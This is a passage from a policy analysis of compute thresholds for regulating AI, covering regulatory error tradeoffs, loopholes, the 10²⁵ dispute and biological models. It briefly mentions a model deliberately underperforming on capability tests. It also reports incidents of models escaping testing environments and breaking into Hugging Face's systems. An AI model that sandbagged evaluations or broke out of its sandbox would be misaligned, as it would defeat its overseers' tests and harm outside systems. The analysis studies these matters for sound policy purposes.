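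Suppose that 20 of the 503 models in the example are trained mainly on biological data, and that these include all three hazardous ones. A legislature could then leave the general line at 10²⁵ and add a line at 10²³ for biological models only. The errors among the 503 models would be:

| Trigger | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ for every model | 3 | 0 |
| 10²⁴ for every model | 1 | 80 |
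| 10²³ for every model | 0 | 500 |
| 10²⁵ in general, 10²³ for biological models | 0 | 17 |

The two-part trigger makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single line at 10²⁴. Even with the full $10 million of duties, its false alarms cost about $57 million per catch, which is less than the single line at 10²³ costs with the cheap test. The two-part trigger does better because it adds a question about the training data, which provides information about hazard that compute doesn't.

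American air pollution law does something similar. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes one permit programme with a threshold of 100 tons of a pollutant a year for listed kinds of facility, such as chemical plants, and 250 tons for all others.

The table overstates how well the two-part trigger works, because it assumes that lawmakers knew which hazards to look for. If one of the three hazardous models were a small chatbot that was good at hacking, the biological line would miss it. The second question may also be hard to answer. Pistillo and colleagues warn that regulators may struggle to verify how much biological data went into a model, or to say how much is enough when a developer has mixed it with other text.

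### When a miss could be catastrophic

The argument for tolerating many false alarms is that a miss can do far more harm. A false alarm costs a developer perhaps $10 million, while a miss could contribute to a pandemic. A regulator who sets the line too low can also raise it the next year, having wasted a year's compliance costs, but one who sets it too high may discover the mistake through a disaster that nobody can undo.

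Heim and Koessler think this kind of precaution largely explains existing thresholds. Regulators cover large models because the models might be dangerous, without being sure that they are. A line well below the most capable models gives a margin of safety, but it also covers many models that later turn out to be harmless. If precaution is the reason for the line, Heim and Koessler expect it to move up as people learn which models are safe. The FRONTIER Act allows only upward revisions, which would suit a precautionary line that starts low, but the bill's line starts as high as any now in law.

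Some regulators go further than the loss formula and treat one large accident as worse than many small ones that together kill as many people. Koessler and colleagues give the example of the Dutch nuclear industry, which accepts a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 of an accident that kills 10 people. For an accident that kills ten times as many, the limit is a hundred times lower, at 1 in 10 million.

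How far the asymmetry justifies lowering an AI threshold depends on the numbers. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and that either the test or the full duties would prevent a quarter of the risk from each hazardous model they catch. (A test prevents something only if somebody acts on the result, so this is generous to the test.) Lowering the line to 10²³ for every model would then look like this:

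| Chance that a hazardous model leads to the catastrophe | Harm prevented per catch | Worth $83 million per catch (test)? | Worth $1.7 billion per catch (full duties)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $2.5 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | $250 million | Yes | No |
| 1 in 100,000 | $25 million | No | No |

### Nobody knows the probabilities

The rows of that table give three different answers, and no one knows which is right. Bommasani and colleagues accept that powerful AI could cause severe and perhaps irreversible harm, but report that experts disagree about how likely it is. Even in better-understood fields, the harm from each kind of error is hard to observe. *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets* therefore runs its calculations twice, weighting a miss 10 times as heavily as a false alarm and then 25 times. The plausible range of weights is far wider for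 AI catastrophes.

Testing reduces uncertainty about a model's risk less than one might hope. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean result should reassure a regulator. Suppose a test uses 520 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, and a risky model would give one on 1 prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model on 1 in 2,000. The risky model is then 0.77 times as likely as the acceptable one to complete the test without giving a harmful answer. A regulator who initially saw a 1 per cent chance that the model was risky would still put the chance at almost 0.8 per cent after a clean result.

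This kind of uncertainty makes the precautionary argument too easy to win. If the catastrophe costs $10 trillion, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing it by covering a model is worth $10 million, enough to pay for the full duties. Few people could prove that the chance is lower for any particular model, even a photo editor. The argument therefore needs a positive reason to think a class of models is dangerous, such as a known way that their capabilities could help someone build a weapon.

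The formula is still useful for working out how much harm each catch must prevent to justify a given threshold. Somebody who wants full duties at 10²³ must believe that each catch prevents more than about $1.7 billion of harm. People can argue about that belief, and reject it, without agreeing on an exact probability.

### Research that nobody does

The cost of coverage so far includes only what developers pay to comply, but some developers will give up rather than comply. Kaplow notes that the prospect of being refused permission affects behaviour long before anyone applies. For example, it can discourage people from training as doctors or companies from looking for new drugs.

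A developer that wants only profit will abandon a model if it expects to earn less from it than coverage costs. Its own loss from doing so therefore can't exceed the cost of coverage, but the loss to everyone else can. A university laboratory that gives away a model for designing vaccines may earn nothing from it, so even the $0.5 million test could stop the project, although the model might have been worth far more to the public.

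In the example, suppose the $10 million duties led developers to abandon 50 of the 500 harmless models, each of which would have been worth $40 million to people other than the developer. That would add $2 billion to the $5 billion cost of false alarms and raise the cost of each catch from $1.7 billion to about $2.3 billion. A few of the abandoned models might have been worth billions each, as a good antibiotic would be, which would make the asymmetry between misses and false alarms much weaker. This objection is strongest against heavy duties on small scientific models, where much of the benefit goes to others, and weak against requiring a large company to notify the government.

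### Regulators with too much to read

False alarms also use up officials' time, which can cause them to miss hazardous models. Suppose a regulator can study 100 models a year properly. With a high line, it covers 50 models, 5 of them hazardous, and studies them all. With a lower line, it covers 553 models, 8 of them hazardous. If it picks 100 of these at random, it will study only one or two hazardous models on average, down from 5. In the formula, lowering the line has reduced s.

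Economists have studied a related problem in banking. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, Takáts (2011) shows how excessive fines for failing to report money laundering can lead banks to report so much that the reports become less informative. Evidence from Italy is more encouraging. Using Bank of Italy data, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) found in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* that banks filed more reports after inspections, and that the extra reports were not just low-quality ones.

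The comparison with AI is loose. A bank chooses which transactions look suspicious, and Takáts worries that fear of fines will spoil that judgement. A compute threshold requires no judgement from the developer, whose report shows only that its model is large enough to meet the threshold. The regulator has to do all the sorting, but if it started with the largest models and those trained on worrying data, lowering the threshold would take little attention away from the models it already watched.

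### Why not put the risk itself into the law?

If the aim is to cover models whose expected harm is too great, a statute could state the limit directly. Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI call this a risk threshold, meaning a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries use such thresholds. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

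In practice, a risk threshold is much closer to a standard than to a rule, even though it contains a number, because someone has to estimate each model's risk before anyone knows which side of the number it falls on.

A limit on estimated risk avoids the errors that come from using compute or some harmless ability as a stand-in for danger. It can measure hacking and biological weapons on the same scale, such as expected deaths, so that a legislature doesn't accidentally tolerate far more risk from one than from the other. Because the limit is set before the risk is estimated, a company can't look at its result and then decide that this much risk is acceptable.

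But the estimates aren't good enough. There have been few AI accidents to learn from, and the worst outcomes are rare events or ones nobody has imagined. Knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might want to misuse them. Agreeing on the limit would be hard too. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite limits in other industries and countries ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year.

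A risk threshold also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and small adjustments compound. If an estimate multiplies the chances of success at five stages of a biological attack, a company that halves each of them will cut the total to 1/32 of its original value. As one remedy, the paper suggests assigning each stage to a different assessor, so that no one person can steer the result.

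Koessler and colleagues therefore advise using risk estimates to inform a trigger, not as the trigger itself. A regulator would first decide how much additional risk is acceptable, then trace how a model could contribute to harm and find the level of ability at which the estimated risk exceeds that limit. Companies would test their models for that level, such as the ability to give a certain amount of practical help with making a pathogen. Compute would serve only as an early filter for which models need testing.

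As with any rule, the regulator does the difficult work once. An error in the estimate still puts the line in the wrong place, but it is the same place for every developer, and outsiders can criticise it. Even here the paper would treat the estimate as one consideration among several. A company might reasonably keep a capability threshold that the estimate suggests is too lax, if it had good reason to distrust the estimate. Estimates for individual models could still have a smaller role. For example, a high estimate could mean that a company has to notify its board or the regulator, or run more tests.

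The advice depends on capability tests being much more reliable than risk estimates, as Koessler and colleagues believe they are. Heim and Koessler are more cautious about the tests, because it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, and a company might deliberately make its model do badly, or the model might even do so itself. They also think that estimating risk takes too much work to replace compute as the first filter.

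## What do compute thresholds catch, and what do they miss?

A first filter has to sort models before anyone has tested them, so it can't use most of what a regulator would like to know. Capability tests need a finished model, and user numbers aren't available until after release. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best remaining measure. They claim that every model above the threshold deserves a closer look, not that every one is dangerous.

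### The case for compute

Training compute is a sign of danger because of scaling laws. Researchers have found that a model's loss, the error in its predictions, falls in a regular pattern as developers increase compute along with data and parameters. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and many capabilities have harmful uses. For example, a model that is better at finding flaws in software is also more useful to people who want to exploit them. Heim and Koessler add that people use capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily, so their failures do more damage.

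Loss falls smoothly as training compute increases, but particular abilities can improve suddenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Its first versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and scores then jumped at about 2 × 10²² operations. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing marking, and that a test with partial credit would show steady progress. But according to the article, the all-or-nothing result is often the one that matters, since a self-driving car either crashes or doesn't. A regulator can therefore infer from compute that a model is probably more capable than its predecessors, but not which dangerous abilities it has gained.

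Compute thresholds are also practical, because developers can easily calculate a training run's compute before it starts and outsiders can check the figure. A company that rents out chips knows how long a customer used them, and can report the total without seeing the model or its data. One Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs at most 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy at least 10,000 of them for a year. A customer could hardly hide a run that large from the owner of the chips, but if a developer has its own data centres, no outside provider sees how much compute it uses.

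Compute also costs money, so a high threshold excludes universities, hobbyists and most small companies without a separate exemption. The threshold is fairly hard to evade, because with a given design and training method, a developer who trains less to stay below it gets a weaker model, which is roughly what the regulator wanted.

Heim and Koessler would attach notification and testing duties to the threshold but leave most other AI law independent of compute. A law against discrimination in hiring, for example, need not depend on how much compute went into the software.

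Using a compute threshold only as a first filter makes false alarms easier to accept, because a later test can clear a harmless model that the threshold flags. But if the threshold misses a hazardous model, no later stage will examine it. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and say that other kinds of regulation partly address those risks.

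A government that watches the largest models closely gets useful warning of what much smaller ones may be able to do in a few years. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that if the most advanced developers act responsibly, people will have time to understand new capabilities and build defences before those capabilities spread. But a compute threshold gives nobody the power to act on the warning once a capability has reached models below the threshold. There is also no warning if a capability appears first in a small model, as it might in a specialised biological one.

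### Hooker's objection and Ball's

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made the best-known technical criticism of compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker doubts that compute is a good proxy for risk and warns that any threshold may soon be obsolete. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) quotes Hooker's central point that many techniques "dramatically improve performance" without adding to the training compute that a law counts.

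Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's paper oversimplifies the purpose of compute thresholds and misdescribes the laws that use them. A threshold shouldn't be treated as a measurement of danger, so showing that it measures danger badly doesn't refute the case for using one. They also expect efficiency gains to weaken the link between compute and risk gradually, which would leave regulators time to adjust.

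The first half of this reply is convincing. The second depends on how fast "gradually" is, and on whether officials have the power to move the threshold in the right direction. Heim and Koessler say the right direction isn't obvious. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but cheaper computing is a reason to raise it if many poorly funded developers would otherwise be covered.

The policy analyst Dean Ball makes an economic argument against compute thresholds in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024). He compares them with American banking law, which regulates banks by size. That law also creates bad incentives, but firms generally want to grow, whereas AI developers would try to reduce their compute even without a law, because it is a cost. A threshold gives them one more reason to do so. As evidence of how fast costs can fall, Ball cites an open model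 from Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with about one eighteenth of the parameters. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, had meanwhile combined existing open models into a better one without training anything from scratch.

Ball concludes that lawmakers face an unattractive choice. If they keep raising the threshold to follow the largest models, smaller developers will soon match those models' capabilities while staying below it. If they leave the threshold where it is, it will eventually cover much of the industry.

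The premise is right, but developers have mostly spent the savings from lower costs on more capable models rather than training smaller ones. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, even though developers had to pay for it throughout. The most capable models have therefore tended to remain among those trained with the most compute, where a threshold can catch them. Ball's argument applies much better to the models just behind them, which are cheaper to make and nearly as good.

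A law can also soften the choice between Ball's two options by keeping its compute threshold fixed and adding a test of the developer's size, as the American statutes do with revenue. Few small firms then come under the law as computing gets cheaper. But the size test solves only the problem of false alarms, and it may add misses.

Ball also argued that a threshold covering only the largest companies would add little, because those companies already took safety seriously in 2024. That argument has aged badly. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Good intentions at large companies evidently don't make oversight redundant. Ball did accept that reporting requirements for the very largest training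 runs could be useful.

### How capable models end up below the line

Better training methods are the most general cause. Research that *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites found that improved algorithms were worth a doubling of the compute budget every nine months. Put the other way round, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every nine months. If a model needs C operations today, an equally good one will need

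C × ½^(t/d)

operations after t months, where d is the halving time. The executive order of October 2023 set its line at 10²⁶ operations. Three years contain four periods of nine months, so by October 2026 a developer could have matched a 10²⁶ model from 2023 with a sixteenth of the compute, or about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is below even the European line.

The nine-month figure comes from research on models from 2024 and earlier, and progress may well be faster now. The next table shows how much this matters.

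| Compute needed halves every | After one year, a 10²⁶ model needs | After three years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 4 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 30 months |
| 6 months | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 20 months |
| 3 months | 6 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²² | 10 months |

In the case shown in the bottom row, a legislature that revised its threshold every year would still be more than a factor of ten behind by each new revision.

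A compute threshold need not fall as fast as the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Heim and Koessler point out that the right threshold also depends on how many people want to do harm and how well society can defend itself. If software companies have used last year's models to find and fix flaws in their software, a small model that matches those models' hacking ability may do little damage. Defences against a new pathogen take far longer to build, so the absolute level of ability matters more there.

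Distillation is quicker than waiting for better algorithms. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing an existing model this way can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten, so a student model trained with 10²⁵ operations might match one trained from scratch with 10²⁶. Two related techniques, kickstarting and reincarnation, use an older model to speed up the early training of a new one, which can later surpass it.

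The European rules partly allow for this. A recital of the AI Act, which Heim and Koessler quote, includes the generation of synthetic data in a model's cumulative compute, so the operations a teacher model performs to write the student's training text should count. But the amount is small. A teacher with 500 billion parameters performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so writing a trillion tokens takes

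2 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹² = 10²⁴ FLOP

That is a tenth of the European threshold. It doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher, even though most of the student's ability came from that training.

Developers can also improve a model's performance after training by letting it use more compute on each answer. It can write out a long chain of reasoning first, or produce many candidate answers and choose the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on an answer typically substitutes for about 100 times as much training compute. In mathematics and coding, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times the usual compute can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training compute.

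If an ordinary answer costs one cent, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations could match one trained with 10²⁶ for $1 to $10 an answer. On coding problems, a model trained with 10²² or 10²³ operations might do so for $1,000 to $10,000. No company could offer that to millions of users, but a criminal who needs one working method of breaking into a bank might pay $10,000 for it. These estimates of how much extra computation per answer can make up for less training come from mathematics and ordinary programming, so they may not hold for hacking. They hold for biology only if there is a way to pick out the good answers that is similar to checking a proof or running a program.

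This is a particular problem for a trigger that applies before training, because a user may be the one who uses the extra compute, months after release. The developer can't report a figure that depends on what users will do later.

Finally, compute thresholds largely miss improvements that developers make to a model between its main training run and its release. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these improvements can raise performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, yet the fine-tuning involved usually uses only about 1 per cent of the original compute. For example, fine-tuning would bring a model whose main run used 8 × 10²⁴ operations to 8.08 × 10²⁴. That is still below the European threshold, although the model may now perform like an unimproved one trained with between 4 × 10²⁵ and 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Counting fine-tuning compute towards the threshold, as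 California does, therefore does little to catch such models.

Nearly every developer fine-tunes its models, so lawmakers can set a compute threshold that allows for an ordinary amount of improvement. The threshold will then miss models that have improved much more than usual. Multiplying all these savings together would also be wrong, because researchers estimated them separately, and a distilled model that has already learned most of its teacher's skills may gain less from more fine-tuning.

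### Closing the loopholes

A model can fall below a compute threshold just because its developer wanted to save money. Pistillo and Villalobos are concerned with developers who deliberately keep their models under the threshold. They quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who warned that a compute threshold rewards companies for getting their models under it even if the models are no less dangerous.

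In the paper's main example, a developer has a model below the compute threshold and wants a better one. Training a larger model from scratch would exceed the threshold. Heavily fine-tuning the existing model might produce similar gains, and it was unclear whether that compute counted under the Biden executive order. The paper examines four such techniques and proposes a fix for each.

| Technique | What the developer does | Proposed repair |
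|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Keeps training an existing model | Count the extra compute once it exceeds 15% of the original training |
| Reuse, including distillation | Trains a new model with help from an old one | Allow for a saving of up to about ten times |
| Expansion | Enlarges a trained model and continues from there | Allow for a saving of 20 to 76% |
| Extra compute when answering | Trains less and spends more on each answer | Take the answering compute into account |

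To apply the third repair, a regulator would divide the compute actually used by one minus the share saved. If a developer used 8 × 10²⁵ operations in total and expansion saved half, the model would count as 1.6 × 10²⁶ and cross the American line. With a saving of 76 per cent, the top of the range, a developer could match a 10²⁶ model with 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

The 15 per cent figure for fine-tuning comes from data in which performance rose by about 2 per cent, a statistically significant amount, once fine-tuning reached 14.4 per cent of the original compute. Heim and Koessler would rather not count fine-tuning. They argue that scaling laws describe only the main training run, that fine-tuning uses little compute, and that other developers fine-tune published models so often that remeasuring compute each time would be impractical. Apart from a small robotics model, the largest share they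 knew of was about 14 per cent, so in 2024 the proposed rule would have affected almost nobody. The rule would matter more if developers began to use a large part of their compute after the main run.

The repair for distillation is more important and harder to apply. Distillation can cut the compute needed by up to ten times, but for many distilled models the saving is smaller. If a regulator applied the full factor to all of them, it would in effect lower their European threshold to 10²⁴, which would catch more hazardous models and a great many harmless ones. If it estimated the saving case by case, the threshold would lose most of its appeal. A company that rents out chips can count a customer's operations, but it can't tell whether another model wrote the training text. A distillation multiplier would be less simple than a plain count and harder for outsiders to verify, and the California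 Department of Technology must apply both criteria.

Pistillo and Villalobos admit that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure these savings. They also mention techniques they haven't analysed, such as compression and scaffolding (software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps). Like detailed rules in general, a list of repairs covers only the tricks its drafters knew about.

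An early draft of California's Senate Bill 1047, the predecessor of the law now in force, tried to deal with all of them in one clause. It covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. The compute threshold would therefore have fallen automatically as algorithms improved. But developers would have had to predict benchmark scores before training, and those scores measure general ability, not danger. The final bill instead covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, and models made by fine-tuning one of those with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of over $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, he questioned whether lawmakers should use cost and compute at all, or should evaluate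 a system's actual risks.

### More models above a fixed line

As methods improve, developers can train capable models with less compute than a threshold specifies. Bigger budgets and cheaper chips also push harmless models over the threshold. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the research group Epoch AI's public list of large models included about 20 trained with more than 10²⁵ operations at the end of December 2024, and none trained with more than 10²⁶.

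The number of models above a threshold can grow quickly. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, or tenfold every 20 months. If every developer had kept up that pace, the 20 models above 10²⁵ at the end of 2024 would have had 20 counterparts above 10²⁶ by about the end of August 2026. A hundredfold increase takes 40 months, so the more than 200 models above 10²³ at around the end of 2024 would have about 200 counterparts above 10²⁵ in 2028.

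This arithmetic is crude and assumes that small developers increase their training runs as fast as large ones do. Figures from late 2026 suggest that even large developers don't do so for every model. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, the leading models had reached about 10²⁷ operations, about what fourfold growth would produce. But Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December that most of the Claude models the company released that year used less than 10²⁶.

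If that pattern holds generally, a count based on the largest training runs overstates how many models a 10²⁶ threshold covers. The threshold will produce fewer false alarms than expected, but it will also miss a larger number of capable models.

### The dispute over 10²⁵

McCandlish made the disclosure while defending a lower American threshold. A draft bill circulating in Congress in October 2026 would treat models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had already criticised the bill that month and said that Anthropic had written it. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

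Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November. According to EconoTimes, he argued that the proposed compute threshold is about 100 times below the leading models, so rules meant for those models would impose costs on smaller firms and independent developers. Richer companies could absorb those costs more easily, which would help established laboratories, including Anthropic, against their competitors.

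A rough calculation shows why the concern is reasonable. At 40 per cent of its top speed, an A100 chip would need about 22 million hours to perform 10²⁵ operations, which would cost $33 million at an assumed price of $1.50 an hour. Duties costing $10 million would add almost a third to a start-up's bill for that training run, but only about 0.3 per cent to the bill of a company training at 10²⁷. Few start-ups spend $33 million on a training run at present. But if the price of computing halved every two years, the same run would cost about $8 million after four years, less than the duties themselves. Sacks's word "eventually" is therefore important, because the objection is weak against a 10²⁵ threshold today and gets stronger each year that the threshold stays fixed.

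McCandlish, however, defended the lower threshold for large developers. If the law has a separate, working test of size, a start-up can cross 10²⁵ without taking on the heavy duties. Much of the disagreement is then about what "large" means. A revenue test like California's exempts nearly all start-ups, even very well-funded ones. A test based on spending would cover the well-funded ones, and also some firms that Sacks wants to protect.

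A model that a 10²⁶ threshold misses may come from one of the largest laboratories in the world, as McCandlish's disclosure shows, though people tend to imagine such models as the work of a university or a small company. A laboratory of that size already employs safety staff and lawyers, so it could meet the duties for one more model at modest cost. By the reasoning about expected loss, these omissions are the least expensive to correct. A threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers would cover many of these models. A rule that covered every model from a company that has trained at least one above 10²⁶ might also do so, though it would miss a large company that kept all its models below that threshold.

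California's law leaves out smaller models from large laboratories because the legislature narrowed the bill. According to a California Assembly committee document, amendments excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered, and instead had the Department of Technology make yearly recommendations.

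OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that in July 2026 its models broke out of an internal security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to McCandlish, a California review found that the 10²⁶ compute threshold had left incidents of this kind out of scope. Publicly, the state gave the less specific explanation that the breach did not meet the law's threshold for reporting, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

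The breach may have fallen outside the law because the models were too small or because the harm was too slight, and only the first would be a failure of the compute threshold. If the models had used more than 10²⁶ operations, a lower threshold would not have brought the breach under the law. The recommendations the Governor of California announced in November would address both possibilities, because they include baseline standards for all AI companies and broader incident reporting. A legislature that wanted to address only one would need to know which had kept the breach outside the law.

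## Can a size threshold find dangerous biological models?

Biological models learn from DNA, proteins or other molecules instead of ordinary text, and researchers use them to design drugs, vaccines and enzymes. Dangerous ones are hard to identify with a compute threshold because most biological models are small, and two models of the same size can differ greatly in how much they would help somebody make a pathogen.

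### What the models learn

A DNA model trains much as a chatbot does, by predicting the next letter of a sequence. Its alphabet is the four nucleotides that make up DNA. A protein model does something similar with 20 amino acids. To predict well, a model must learn the patterns that evolution left in the sequences, such as which changes to a gene usually damage it.

Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, a 2024 survey of nearly a hundred of these models, lists uses such as predicting a protein's shape, designing new proteins and finding the stretches of DNA that control genes. Developers can often adapt a model built for one use to another. For example, Google DeepMind built AlphaFold 2 to predict protein shapes, and researchers later adapted it to predict which small changes to human proteins disrupt their function.

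A model that predicts how mutations affect a virus could help someone design a vaccine or make the virus more dangerous. A model's ability to make these predictions depends a lot on whether its training data included viruses. The clearest evidence comes from Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues left viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as people, other animals and plants, out of the training data, as they explain in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. The model predicted the sequences of these viruses badly, and when testers tried to make it produce proteins from human viruses, the results were effectively random.

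Fine-tuning can partly fill that gap. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that some of them fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans, and that it then predicted other human viruses better. Fine-tuning a language model usually takes about 1 per cent of the original training compute. If that was also true for Evo 2, the total rose from 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations to about 2.27 × 10²⁴. No sensible compute threshold would separate the two versions.

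Epoch AI's survey notes that protein models have improved greatly with more parameters and compute. But GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* leaves open how far compute predicts what biological tools can do. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a later survey of 1,196 models, concludes that data supply and quality seem to limit progress more than compute does, and that compute might matter even less for misuse.

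### The 10²³ line in the 2023 executive order

President Biden's executive order set a threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than its general one. It covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the model was trained "using primarily biological sequence data" (Federal Register, 2023). Companies whose models exceeded either threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, their security and the results of their safety tests, including tests related to biological weapons.

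The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. Both numbers applied only until the Secretary had defined those conditions. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports on models above 10²⁶ operations, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. President Trump revoked the order four months later.

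The state laws in California, New York and Illinois did not restore the lower threshold, and neither did the draft Great American AI Act or the FRONTIER Act. A White House order of June 2026 gives the government access to some models for up to 30 days before release, but developers take part voluntarily and the order concerns cybersecurity (Benjamin Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026, *The time window before biological AI spreads*). The European Union's 10²³ guideline uses the same number but is meant for language, image and video models, not for models like Evo 2, which generates DNA.

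The American wording had weaknesses even while it was in force. Epoch AI pointed out in 2024 that a model can be trained on a great deal of biological data without being trained "primarily" on it. The roughly 7 billion protein sequences then known came to about 1.4 trillion tokens. A general model trained on 10 trillion tokens could include all of them, and they would make up only 14 per cent of its data. If training that model took 10²⁵ operations, it would have used a hundred times the computation set by the biological threshold, but the threshold would not have applied to it.

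A developer could also have diluted its data on purpose. If "primarily" means more than half, the developer of a model trained on 9.3 trillion DNA tokens could have avoided the reporting requirement by adding 9.3 trillion tokens of text. That would have roughly doubled the cost of training, which is a lot to pay to avoid some reports, so accidental dilution probably mattered more.

The order also had two gaps unrelated to size. The phrase "biological sequence data" left out models trained on small molecules, such as the drug-discovery model that proposed analogues of nerve agents. The order also required "companies" to report models, whereas it required companies, individuals and other organisations to report large computing clusters. Read literally, the model-reporting rule exempted universities, which Epoch AI's later survey found produce the vast majority of publicly documented biological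 models.

### Which models crossed the line

Brixi and colleagues estimated the training compute of several leading models:

| Model | Trained on | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 (40 billion parameters) | DNA | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | 22 times above |
| ESM3, largest version | Proteins | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | 11 times above |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Proteins | 6 × 10²³ | 6 times above |
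| Evo 1 | DNA | 1.26 × 10²² | One eighth of it |

The figure for Evo 2 matches the usual formula, since 6 × (40.3 × 10⁹) parameters × (9.3 × 10¹²) tokens is 2.25 × 10²⁴. For ESM3, with 98 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, the formula gives about 4.5 × 10²³, less than half the estimate, perhaps because the model went through some of its data more than once. Both ESM3 numbers are above the 10²³ threshold, but for a model closer to it, whether the law applied could depend on how the compute was counted.

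The order had little effect on any of these models. Researchers at Tsinghua University and BioMap, a Chinese company, had trained xTrimoPGLM-100B before President Biden signed the order. Evo 2 launched on 19 February 2025, a month after the order's revocation (AIwire, *Cracking Biology’s Code With Evo 2, an AI Trained on 100K Species*, 2025).

In 2024 Epoch AI found more than a dozen other models within a factor of ten of the threshold, and estimated that compute for biological models had grown eight- to tenfold a year. At that rate, most of those models would have had successors above the threshold within about a year. But according to Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, most of the growth came between 2017 and 2021, and it has since slowed. The threshold may therefore have covered only a handful of very large models for longer than the 2024 figures suggest.

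Most biological models are far smaller. Training compute ranged from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ operations among the models for which the 2026 survey could find or estimate it. An A100 chip can perform 10¹⁷ operations in a few minutes. All four models in the table are below the European threshold of 10²⁵, and even Evo 2 used about 2.3% of the compute at which the American state laws apply.

### Rating the tools instead of measuring them

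RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to identify worrying tools directly (Zakaria 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). They divided the field into eight categories, such as protein engineering, vaccine design and predicting the properties of pathogens. They found 1,131 tools and picked out 57 that represented the state of the art. They scored each of these on the abilities somebody could misuse, its maturity and how easily available it was, then combined the scores.

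RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 tools "Red", 15 "Amber" and 29 as needing no immediate action. Red tools made up 23 per cent of the group, and more than 60 per cent of them were open source. That 23 per cent can't be applied to all biological AI, because the researchers chose these 57 tools for being advanced and didn't score the other 1,074. A Red rating is also an expert judgement that a tool needs attention, and doesn't show that the tool could cause a disaster.

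The index does not name the tools it rated (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*), so outsiders can't look up how much compute each Red tool used. But no specialised biological model in the published figures reaches 10²⁵ operations, so the European and American thresholds would probably miss all 13 Red tools, except any that run on a large general-purpose model.

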